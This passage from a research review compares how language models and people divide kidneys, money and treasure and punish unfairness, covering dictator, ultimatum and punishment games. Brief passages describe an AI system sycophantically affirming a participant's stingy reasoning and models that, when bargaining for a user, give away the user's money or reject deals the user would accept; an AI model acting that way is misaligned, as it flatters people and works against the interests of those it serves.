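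Which groups came out ahead depended on the information and the task. When Murray and colleagues withheld blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than expected from their share of the list, and Gemini chose men more often. Without these medical details, Gemini also chose fewer Black candidates as its top pick than it did with them, but placed more Black candidates high in its full rankings. The candidates were real people who also differed in waiting time and distance from the donor, so an uneven result doesn't establish bias on its own. But as in Lukk's test, an auditor could reach opposite conclusions by changing the format.

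### What fine-tuning can copy

Dickerson and colleagues tried to bring four open models closer to people by fine-tuning them (training them further) on human decisions. The data came from 132 people, who had each made 40 choices about kidney allocation. The researchers used 30 of each person's choices for training and the other 10 for testing. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly predicted 54 to 58 percent of the choices, little better than chance. Afterwards they predicted 69 to 77 percent.

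The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7 percent, but a simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 77.6. A developer who wants to imitate public opinion about a few known features may not need a language model. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because people disagreed and the models weren't told whose choice they were predicting. On the separate set of 14 choices, a model that always gave the majority's answer would have been right 83 percent of the time.

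Training also made the models flip coins, but apparently in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate, but this test seems too strict. Suppose one person in five flips a coin in every scenario, and a model also flips one time in five. The model matches the population's rate but still misses 80 percent of individual people's coin flips. A fairer test would compare how often people and models flip a coin in each scenario.

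The same person may choose differently when given the same choice again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, that repeated some kidney-allocation choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. It repeated six choices in every session and also twice within each session. Repetition within a session helps distinguish changes of mind from carelessness, because few people revise their moral views within minutes.

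Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, trained standard classifiers on similar repeated data and correctly predicted 86 to 92 percent of choices. No classifier could have done this if people had answered at random, so most of their choices must follow some pattern. Separate classifiers for each person were little better than one fitted to everybody, and sometimes worse. Adding a measure of each person's consistency changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sheraz and colleagues suggest that shifting preferences may explain the mixed results. A model that agrees with a person nine times in ten may therefore match her choices about as often as she would repeat them a few days later. To check this, researchers need to ask people the same questions more than once.

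### Judging blame without acting on it

The kidney choices above mix blame with other considerations, because heavy drinking may also make a transplant less likely to succeed. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) avoided this problem in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* by adapting Chan and colleagues' 2024 study of people. Patients A and B need the same kidney, and only B has a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug abuse. B stopped after the diagnosis, and a doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. The participant gives the kidney to A or B or decides randomly, then rates several statements from 1 to 7.

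The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. They also varied whether the patients could have known that the habit was dangerous. This hardly changed people's answers, so the table gives a single average for people.

| | People | Models, when patients knew the risk | Models, when patients could not easily have known |
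|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out on the kidney is B's own fault | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

When the patients knew the risk, the models held B about as responsible for the kidney failure as people did, but gave A the kidney about a third as often. The models decided randomly in 83 percent of all trials. Patients who had been wrongly told that the habit was safe were treated about as leniently as those who could not have known the risk. It made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent.

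There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B about 20 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent of people.

Hosseini and colleagues regard the models' behaviour as a stable commitment to fair procedure. Extended reasoning raised the rate of random decisions slightly, from 82 to 88 percent. The rate stayed at 74 percent or more when the researchers renamed the option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", but fell to 59 percent for "decline to choose". They also examined explanations from five models. In 97 percent of the cases where a model held B highly responsible and still decided randomly, the explanation included an acknowledgement of this responsibility followed by an appeal to fairness. However, the researchers sorted most of the explanations by keyword search, and any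 defence of a random choice is likely to mention fairness.

In the main experiment, a model answered all the questions and scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent. This is the strongest evidence against a fixed commitment to random decisions. Earlier answers had evidently strengthened the pattern, but most of the models' answers still differed from most people's without them.

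This result appears to contradict *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in which models rarely flipped a coin and favoured lighter drinkers. Hosseini and colleagues reply that patients in the earlier study differed in ways that could legitimately matter, whereas those in their own study differed only in culpability. The doctor's assurance is probably important, because with it, drinking no longer helps predict the patient's future. But the models are also newer, and only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies. Running the new scenario without the assurance would test whether it explains the different results.

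The contrast with *FairFund-Bench* is harder to attribute to different models, because both experiments tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Haiku gave less money to people who had caused their own hardship, yet without extended reasoning it decided randomly in every kidney trial involving smoking. One possible reason is that money can be divided, so a model can favour one claimant slightly without leaving the other with nothing. Another is that the money appeals allow a model to consider predictions about the claimant's future. Haiku's answers in a further scenario support the second explanation. The patients needed a hip replacement, and smoking had not caused the problem but made infection after surgery more likely. Haiku chose the non-smoker 85 percent of the time. Only a few models changed in this way, so the explanation may not hold for the rest.

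### Merit against luck

Researchers have tested merit less than need. The appeals to the language models all concern people who need help, though no prompt compares a mild need with a severe one. No experiment in this section involves asking a model to reward good work.

The spectator experiment that Preuss and colleagues ran with MBA students in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) is a suitable test. Researchers could put a language model in the student's place and compare its choices with those of spectators in different countries. A brief search found no experiment that does this.

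The closest study was *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which participants redistributed a contest winner's earnings while chatting with an AI system. In one conversation, there was a 25 percent chance that luck had decided the contest. The participant wanted to give the loser little, and the system asked what minimum amount would still acknowledge that chance. The participant settled on 50 cents out of 3 dollars, and the system replied that this fitted the participant's reasoning. Because the participant made the decision, the conversation doesn't show how the system would have divided the money.

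Two explanations of the results on blame predict different outcomes for such a test. If models give blameworthy claimants less because those claimants deserve less, they should let a productive worker keep more than a lottery winner. If models give them less because the money is likely to do less good, productivity should matter little, since the work is already done and payment can't improve it.

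## Experiments in which the model has a share of its own

In the experiments described so far, the model gained nothing from any division. In dictator and ultimatum games, researchers tell the model that it keeps whatever it doesn't give away. It can't spend the money, so the games show how it behaves in the role of someone with a stake. The results still matter in practice, because when a model bargains for a user, any money it gives away is the user's.

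### Dictators who give half

In the first studies, language models appeared unusually generous. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 leaned towards fair splits in the dictator game more than people do. It also cooperated 65 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people. (In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.) In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared OpenAI models with more than 88,000 people and again found the models more considerate of the other player. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews these and other comparisons, largely from their abstracts, so it is a better guide to the direction of the differences than to their size.

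Many early studies ignored the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight system prompts, including an empty one, short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the much longer prompts of four commercial chatbots. They asked eight models to divide 10 dollars with another participant, wording the request in ten neutral ways and repeating each wording ten times.

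Most models typically split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. When models did not split it evenly, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept more for itself than the others did.

The short system prompts made little difference, but the long ones from DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini much more generous. Claude's long prompt had no such effect. The paper is inconsistent about Llama and DeepSeek, describing each as both responsive and stable. Small differences in wording also changed how much Gemini gave. It gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Gemini also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. Each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers,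 so some of the variation may come from misreadings.

A model that always gives half in the dictator game behaves like the minority of people who split the money evenly. It differs from people as a group mainly in never keeping everything, which many people do.

### Offers that the other player can refuse

A proposer in the ultimatum game has to avoid rejection, so she should offer at least as much as she would give in a dictator game, whether she is selfish or averse to inequality. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used this prediction to test ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They adapted the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' experiment in north-east India, where the largest pot was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. They asked each model 150 times in each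 condition.

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, than in the dictator game, where the other player could not. The other five, including GPT-4o, gave more in the dictator game, which neither selfishness nor inequity aversion can explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, seemed to be an exception. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee.

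Four of the ten models consistently made larger ultimatum offers than the people in India, two consistently made smaller ones, and the other four made larger or smaller ones depending on the size of the pot. The early impression that models are generous therefore doesn't hold for models in general. Models generally offered more when told to decide as a human would, even though many of their offers were already above the human level.

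Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found an even wider range of offers among six models, from an average of 7.5 percent of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. The offers also depended on who was playing. By their estimates for a pot of 10 dollars, Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI system. When it advised a person playing against an AI system, it recommended offering about 10 percent, and when both players were people, it recommended about 25 percent.

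An offer of more than half is hard to explain as fairness, since it leaves the proposer with less than the other player. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback may have made some models too accommodating. In the abstract of another version of the paper, however, they report that these "altruistic" offers reflect the risk that the other player will refuse. If so, the models offered that much because they misjudged what it would take to get a deal, and we can learn little from their offers about whether they value the other player's gain.

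### Estimates of inequity aversion

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated the two parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played both roles in ultimatum games with pots of 2 to 10 units, 100 times in each setting.

| | Gemma-7B | People, in the benchmark that the study uses |
|---|---|---|
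| α, aversion to being behind | 0.454 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| β, aversion to being ahead | 0.542 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

On these figures, Gemma is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people. But neither estimate is reliable. The researchers inferred α from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, and it accepted almost any positive offer. By the formula for the minimum acceptable offer, a responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125, while one with an α of 0.454 refuses anything below about 2.4 units. Accepting every offer sets only an upper limit on α, so Gemma's α could be zero.

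The estimate of β comes from Gemma's average offer as a proposer. A proposer may offer more out of guilt or to avoid rejection, and the estimate does not separate the two motives. A dictator game would have removed the second motive, because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

Even a well-estimated parameter may reflect the prompt as much as the model. According to the trade publication Investment Executive, staff at the Federal Reserve Board found that models tend to make simple economic decisions much as people do, but their behaviour is easy to alter.

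### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model values and how reliably it acts on those values at the same time. Apart from a scaling constant, their formula for the first part is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

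Here X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental benefit or cost. The altruism weight, θₐ, is 0 if the model counts only its own earnings, 0.5 if it counts both players' equally, and 1 if it counts only its partner's. A positive θ_eq means the model values an outcome less when the two players' earnings are further apart. The remaining weights measure how strongly money and the environment influence its choices.

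The second part turns values into choices. In simplified form, the probability of choosing action a from n possible actions is

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{k\,q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{k\,q(b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where q(a) is the utility the model can expect from the action. When k is large, it nearly always picks the best action, and when k is zero, it picks at random. The term with ε (epsilon) allows for occasional lapses. The full version also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action. The researchers then look for the combinations of values and errors that make the observed choices most probable.

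A single choice can't show whether a player cares about her partner or is choosing at random. Suppose she has 10 tokens, and each token she contributes to a common fund returns 0.4 to her and 0.8 to her partner. If she contributes 5, either explanation is possible. But if the partner's return rises to 1.2, a reliable player with an altruism weight of 0.4 should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything, ignoring inequality and the environment. A player who picks at random will average 5 at both rates.

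Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on three two-player games, using 500 random scenarios for each game. In the first game, players contribute to a fund that benefits both. In the second, they risk losing money if their combined contributions are too small. In the third, they can exhaust a shared resource. The model's partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt. The models also completed 15 sets of one-off choices, including divisions of money like those in a dictator game.

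In the one-off choices, all three models gave about equal weight to their own earnings and their partner's. In the games, the weight they gave to their partner's earnings was close to zero. The gap persisted in the last round, which requires no planning ahead, so poor planning alone can't explain it. A model that shares generously in a dictator game may therefore favor its own earnings when they depend on someone else's choices.

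The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. This does not easily explain the even splits in *Benevolent Dictators?*, because a player who values both people's money equally and ignores inequality has no reason to prefer any one split of a fixed pot. The newer models might split the pot differently, or models might choose half because it is the obvious number when they have no other reason to prefer a split.

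The models could act on a preference about inequality when researchers gave them one. In the games, models told to care only about equality had an average estimated weight on it of 0.98 out of a possible 1, and models told to seek inequality averaged −0.99. Instructions worked less well in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), in which newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 played ultimatum games with assigned attitudes. Proposers assigned a "selfless" attitude did not consistently keep 30 percent or less.

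Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to separate preferences from errors in a unique way. They also described each game in only one way, so differences in presentation could have caused part of the gap between the one-off choices and the games.

### Judging a share of pirate treasure

*Fair Like Us?* makes the closest comparison with people, because models and people answered identical questions. In the scenario, four pirates have found ten items of treasure, and somebody has already divided the treasure among them. The participant plays one of the pirates and either judges whether that pirate's share is acceptable or chooses whether to swap it.

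In one of the study's prompts, the participant values the items at 43, 38, 32, 31, 30, 30, 20, 7, 4 and 1 dollars, for a total of 236 dollars. The criteria that don't depend on how the other pirates divided their items set three different minimums for her share.

| Criterion | What it requires | Minimum in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | With four people, a quarter of the total value | 59 |
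| Maximin share | The most she could be sure of if she made four piles and got the worst one | 55 |
| Proportionality up to one good | A quarter of the total once she adds one item that somebody else holds | 16, if somebody else holds the item worth 43 |

The maximin share is 55 because she could make piles worth 55, 58, 61 and 62, and no other arrangement makes the least valuable pile worth more. It sets a minimum for one person's share, unlike the maximin rule, which is used to choose between whole divisions.

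In the prompt, she receives two items together worth 73, so her share is proportional. She could still envy another pirate who holds the items worth 38, 31 and 30, which total 99 to her. Without the item worth 38, that pile would be worth 61, less than her own 73, so her share would still meet EF1 (envy-freeness up to one good). Full envy-freeness implies proportionality, because if she values no other pile above her own, hers must be worth at least the average.

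The 150 human participants were mostly in the United States and Canada. Each answered ten questions in one of five treatments, which differed in what the participant could see and what the question asked. For every person, the researchers gave each model the same ten questions in the same order, keeping its earlier answers in its context. This produced about 1,500 answers per model.

The models matched individual people's yes-or-no answers between 55 percent (DeepSeek-R1) and 67 percent (Phi-4-14B) of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, on which people also agreed with one another. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning didn't reliably match people more often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched them 61 percent of the time.

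The models also applied a stricter standard of fairness than people did. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and four of the models accepted, counting a refusal to swap as acceptance. The first two rows cover only shares that met one of the three criteria in the previous table.

| | People | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant sees only her own items | 80 | 36 | 77 | 33 | 33 |
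| Participant sees everyone's items | 86 | 69 | 73 | 14 | 19 |
| Question asks if the share is acceptable | 73 | 63 | 58 | 25 | 30 |
| Question offers a swap | 31 | 26 | 36 | 46 | 26 |

People and models ranked the criteria in the same order, with envy-freeness first, proportionality second and the weaker standards last. But most models distinguished between the criteria much more sharply, accepting envy-free shares more often than people did and all other shares less often. The models with advanced reasoning almost never accepted a share that met only one of the weaker standards, while people accepted such shares about half the time. These models accepted shares less often when they could see the other piles, apparently because they often preferred one of those piles to their own.

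A model that is strict about fairness may turn down a deal that the person it negotiates for would have accepted, because a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist when the items can't be split.

### Swaps and self-interest

In one treatment, participants knew what each pile was worth to its owner and what the owner would gain or lose from a swap. When a swap could leave both pirates at least as well off, every model made such a swap in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did. Phi-4-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

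*Fair Like Us?* treats the costly swaps as a sign that people care about others, which is plausible, but some of these swaps may be mistakes. People who turn down more than half of the swaps that would hurt nobody may be misreading the numbers or reluctant to part with what they have. Fitting a formula like that of Abels and colleagues to the human swaps could help show whether people give up more when the other pirate gains more.

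Models seem to treat a request to divide money as a question about fairness and an offer to trade as a question about gain. This may explain why these results look inconsistent with the dictator games, in which models gave away half the money or more. A dictator divides a sum with someone else, whereas the pirate already has a share and is offered a trade for it. Abels and colleagues found a similar contrast between one-off divisions and games.

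### How the question selects the criterion

The reasoning some models write before answering supports this explanation. *Fair Like Us?* used a separate language model to label the main criterion in each answer from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B. A second model's judgments agreed substantially with the labels.

When the three models could see only their own items, they had no other piles to compare, and in 75 to 100 percent of answers they checked whether they had a quarter of the total. When they saw all the piles and the question offered a swap, they considered only their own payoff in 65 to 97 percent of answers about shares that weren't envy-free. When the question instead asked whether the share was acceptable, and the models also knew how the others valued their piles, they applied envy-freeness in 56 to 95 percent of answers. If the division was envy-free, the models usually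 said so whichever question they were asked.

These percentages describe the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced their answers. The answers also changed when the question offered a swap. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-70B accepted fewer shares, as people did, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted more. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with prizes or disaster relief.

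So the models mostly pass the format test when the story changes but fail it when the question changes. A developer who writes "Would you like to swap?" instead of "Is this acceptable?" changes the standard that the model applies. *Fair Like Us?* argues that the two questions pose different decisions and so can reasonably get different answers. People's acceptance also fell from 73 to 31 percent between the two questions. Even so, a developer should know which standard a question will invoke, and the paper recommends asking the model to report the standard with each answer.

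### One answer where people give many

People facing the same question often disagree, but a model usually gives one answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gives an example. Participants received 30 cents and could share any amount with a stranger whom the study presented as either "Bayesian" (judging from statistics) or "egalitarian". The median person gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same medians, but it gave those amounts every time, while people's gifts in the two conditions overlapped a good deal. Comparing only the medians would miss this difference.

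Part of this uniformity comes from how researchers run the models. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Fair Like Us?* set it to zero where it could, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. But zero temperature can't explain why the models separated the fairness criteria so sharply, or why DeepSeek and Claude in *Benevolent Dictators?* stayed so close to an even split at ordinary temperatures.

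*Fair Like Us?* also fine-tuned two models on the human answers to try to bring them closer to people. Phi-4-14B improved on the questions about acceptability, but only by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by over 40 percent.

A measure that counts individual matches rewards a model for always giving the most common answer, even though this erases disagreement among people. Suppose 73 of 100 people accept their share. A model that always accepts matches 73 percent of individual answers. One that accepts at random 73 percent of the time reproduces the spread of answers but matches only about 61 percent of them (0.73² + 0.27²). Training could still teach a model the right probabilities, but at temperature zero it would always give its most likely answer.

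*Fair Like Us?* attributes the problem to the size of the dataset. The dataset has about four human answers for each of its 372 distinct questions, too few to show how opinion divides on any one question. More answers per question would help, as long as researchers also compared the whole distribution of answers and let the model's answers vary.

### Whether models recite famous games

Thousands of textbooks and papers discuss dictator and ultimatum games, so a model may repeat what it has read without weighing the payoffs. Teo argues that models retrieve the standard solution to a famous game, whereas people work it out with limited attention and so depart from it. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) provides some evidence for retrieval. The models' reasoning sometimes named the ultimatum game, and GPT-4 played the standard version rationally, but not fully so when researchers added a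 third turn, which reverses who makes the final offer and who decides on it.

Retrieval doesn't explain the results as a whole, however. The textbook solution for a dictator is to keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 did this, but most of the models in *Benevolent Dictators?* did not. A model that instead repeated the experimental literature would give about 28 percent as a dictator and offer about 40 percent as a proposer. No body of results would explain Llama 3.2's offer of 68 percent. Araujo and Uhlig also examined the models' explanations and think copying from the literature plays little or no role, although a model could copy without its explanation showing it.

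Several designs make a recited answer easier to recognise. Teo proposes rewording the game, as Einwiller and colleagues did. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses every whole-dollar pot from 5 to 15 dollars and allows only whole-dollar gifts, so a model can't split the odd amounts evenly. It also finds that reasoning models give more after prompts that induce sadness, as people tend to, so these models don't just repeat a fixed number.

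Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game with 100 dollars in which the other player receives only a quarter of what the dictator gives up. A model that repeats the usual even split will give up 50 dollars, leaving the other player with 12.50. A model that equalizes payoffs will give up 80, leaving both players with 20. A model that maximizes the total will keep everything. Each dollar given up shrinks the dictator's lead by 1.25 dollars instead of the usual 2, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that the dictator will give only if β is above 0.8. Gemma-7B, with an estimated β of 0.542, should therefore give half in the ordinary game and nothing in this one.

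*Fair Like Us?* avoids famous cases by drawing the value of each item at random. No model could have memorised the answers for those particular ten items, but it could have memorised the rule that a fair share is at least a quarter. The answers shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since people also learn fairness rules from others. However, the models apply a learned rule when asked whether a share is acceptable, and respond mainly to their own gain when offered a swap. Random values alone can't show which of these they would follow in a real negotiation.

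## Paying to punish unfairness, and what a cost is to an AI system

In a third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to punish an unfair division. Researchers can measure cost sensitivity, or how much fair behaviour falls as its price rises, by raising the price of punishing while keeping the division the same. The measurement is harder to interpret for a language model than for a person, because it isn't clear that the model loses anything when it pays.

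### An observer with ten points

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave people and language models the same punishment game. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, splits the points with the other, the receiver. The split is 15:15, 16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10, and the divider keeps the larger share if it is uneven. An observer with 10 points of her own then accepts the split or pays to cut the divider's points to zero. The receiver keeps the same points either way. Punishing costs from 0 to 9 points, which makes 60 combinations of split and cost. Each round involves new players, so the observer can't build a reputation or influence later splits by punishing.

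In the first study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played all 60 rounds. So did 4,068 model agents, created by giving each of four models 1,017 character descriptions copied from the human participants' age, gender and psychological test scores. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Only o3-mini and R1 reason at length before answering. The large number of agents makes the averages precise, but we can't infer from it how other models would behave.

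People punished more often when the split was more unequal and less often when the price was higher. In the study's regression, each extra point on the price lowered the odds that a person would punish by about a quarter, and each point moved from the receiver to the divider raised those odds by about 80 percent. People were therefore willing to pay roughly 2 points more to punish for each extra point taken from the receiver.

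All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed high as splits became more unequal, as if they followed a rule to punish any unequal split. They also responded less than people did to the price of punishing. The two reasoning models behaved more like people than the other two did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

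A 16:14 split is only mildly unfair. The players earned the points together, and the observer doesn't know who did more of the work, so a person might allow the divider a point for merit. Punishing also wastes points. If the observer spends 9 points to punish a 20:10 split, the three players finish with 11 points between them instead of 40. This conflicts with the concern for the largest total that many models showed when they divided goods.

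Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the price and two ratings of emotion, then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. Price accounted for 30.7 percent of the total contribution for people and between 11.2 and 27.7 percent for the models. The researchers also calculated a signed version, in which a negative number means that the factor reduced punishment.

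| | Effect of price | Effect of reported emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

The emotion figures are harder to interpret than the price figures. Every price appeared with every split, so the program could separate the effect of price from the effect of the split. But unfair splits make people and models report worse feelings, so the program could attribute the same choice to either the split or the emotion.

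### Asking about feelings

The emotion ratings were meant to explain observers' behaviour, but they also changed it. In the first study, observers rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after choosing. When Liu and colleagues removed these questions in a second study, punishment fell. The questions affected o3-mini about as much as they affected people, and affected the other three models more. They also made the models more likely to punish slightly unequal splits and less responsive to price. The questionnaire therefore probably explains part of the difference between people and models in the first study.

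Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. For people, they ruled out that any extra task would have the same effect as rating emotions. People who answered a maths question on the same kind of grid didn't punish more than before, and those who rated their feelings punished somewhat more than those who did the maths. The main evidence for the models compares asking about emotion with asking nothing. When a model rates its feelings about a split at −80, that strong condemnation becomes part of the text it continues from. The model may then punish because that is consistent with the text, whether or not anything like an emotion produced the number.

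### What inequity aversion predicts

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion also predicts that some observers will pay to punish, but for an odd reason. Take an observer whose α (aversion to being behind) is 1 and whose β (aversion to being ahead) is 0.25, and let the split be 20:10. If she accepts, she has 10 points, 10 fewer than the divider and the same as the receiver. With two other players, the formula halves each penalty:

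$$U_{\text{accept}} = 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 5$$

If she pays a price c to punish, she has 10 − c. She is now c behind the receiver and 10 − c ahead of the divider, who has nothing:

$$U_{\text{punish}} = 10 - c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{0.25}{2}(10-c) = 8.75 - 1.375c$$

Punishing is better if c is below 3.75/1.375, or about 2.7 points. The same calculation for other splits gives the following prices.

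| Split | Utility if she accepts | Utility if she punishes | Punishing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 5 | 6.25 − 1.375c | 0.9 |
| 16:14 | 5 | 6.75 − 1.375c | 1.3 |
| 18:12 | 5 | 7.75 − 1.375c | 2.0 |
| 20:10 | 5 | 8.75 − 1.375c | 2.7 |

This observer would pay up to about 0.9 points to punish a divider who split the points equally. He has done nothing unfair, but he has 15 points and she has 10. The second column shows that she is equally unhappy with every split, because the other two players are always 10 points ahead of her in total. She pays more to punish an unequal split only because the receiver has fewer points, so she ends up less far behind the receiver, and not because of how the divider treated the receiver.

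Other values of α and β don't solve the problem. In this game, each extra point taken from the receiver raises the most the observer will pay to punish by α/(2 + α − β) points. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, this is always less than 1, but the regression implies about 2 for people. The formula doesn't fit the AI models either. To pay 9 points to punish a 20:10 split, an observer would need an α more than 18 above her β. With β at 0.25, she would then also pay more than 4 points to punish an equal split, but the models usually accepted equal splits.

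Someone who enforces a norm of equal division compares the other two players with each other. *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* models third-party punishment this way. A dictator has 100 units and gives away m, and the observer's expected spending on punishment is

$$P = k\,[(100-m)-m]$$

if m is at most 50, and nothing above that. If k is 0.1, the observer spends 8 units on a dictator who gave 10 and 2 units on one who gave 40, and she leaves an equal division alone. This matches what people do in many places. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people in all 15 small-scale societies in one comparison punished some unfairness, less as the offer approached half, and almost never punished offers above half.

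Like norm enforcers, the models in *Outraged AI* punished unequal splits and did not punish equal ones, but their response was too abrupt to fit this formula. A rule to punish all inequality describes them better. That rule still hasn't been shown to be a norm by Bicchieri's definition, because nobody tested whether the models would stop punishing if they learned that other observers left such splits unpunished.

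### Punishing on someone else's behalf

An experiment in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also shows the difference between inequity aversion and norm enforcement. Models could give up a fixed 6 points to remove 30 from another player. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points and the partner had kept everything, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. In the other, the model kept its 100 points and saw one player take points from another, which left the taker with 130 and the other player with 50.

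By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player should punish her own partner if her α is above 0.25, but should punish someone who took from a stranger only if it is at least 0.4. Anyone who pays to punish on a stranger's behalf should therefore also pay to punish on her own behalf. But OpenAI's GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 of 100 trials and its own partner in only 13. The reasoning model o1 punished the taker in 59 and its partner in 4. Self-centred inequity aversion can't explain these results. Concern for the victim could, and so could a rule against taking, since the partner had only failed to give.

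Li and Shirado found less consistent effects of reasoning than Liu and colleagues did. Reasoning versions of OpenAI and Google models punished the taker less often than the ordinary versions, but those of DeepSeek and Anthropic models punished more often. DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 trials. These increases don't fit the finding in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning models maximise their expected gain unless told otherwise. Li and Shirado tested only one price for punishing, so a drop in punishment could mean that a model gave more weight to the cost or less to the offence.

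*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study using the same game as *Outraged AI*, found partly different results for individual models. It tested five models and 54 people. Price again had little effect on DeepSeek-V3's decisions, and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B almost never punished. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people, while in the later study GPT-3.5 behaved least like them. The two studies share some authors, so different prompts or model versions probably explain the discrepancy, and GPT-3.5's strange response to price may not be a stable feature of the model.

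### Groups that can punish

When people play a game repeatedly, paying to punish can help the whole group. In a public goods game, members put money into a fund that grows and is then shared equally, so each does best by letting the others pay. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models play a version where a member can then spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Members are also tempted to leave the punishing to others, because everyone gains from better behaviour but only the punisher pays for the punishment.

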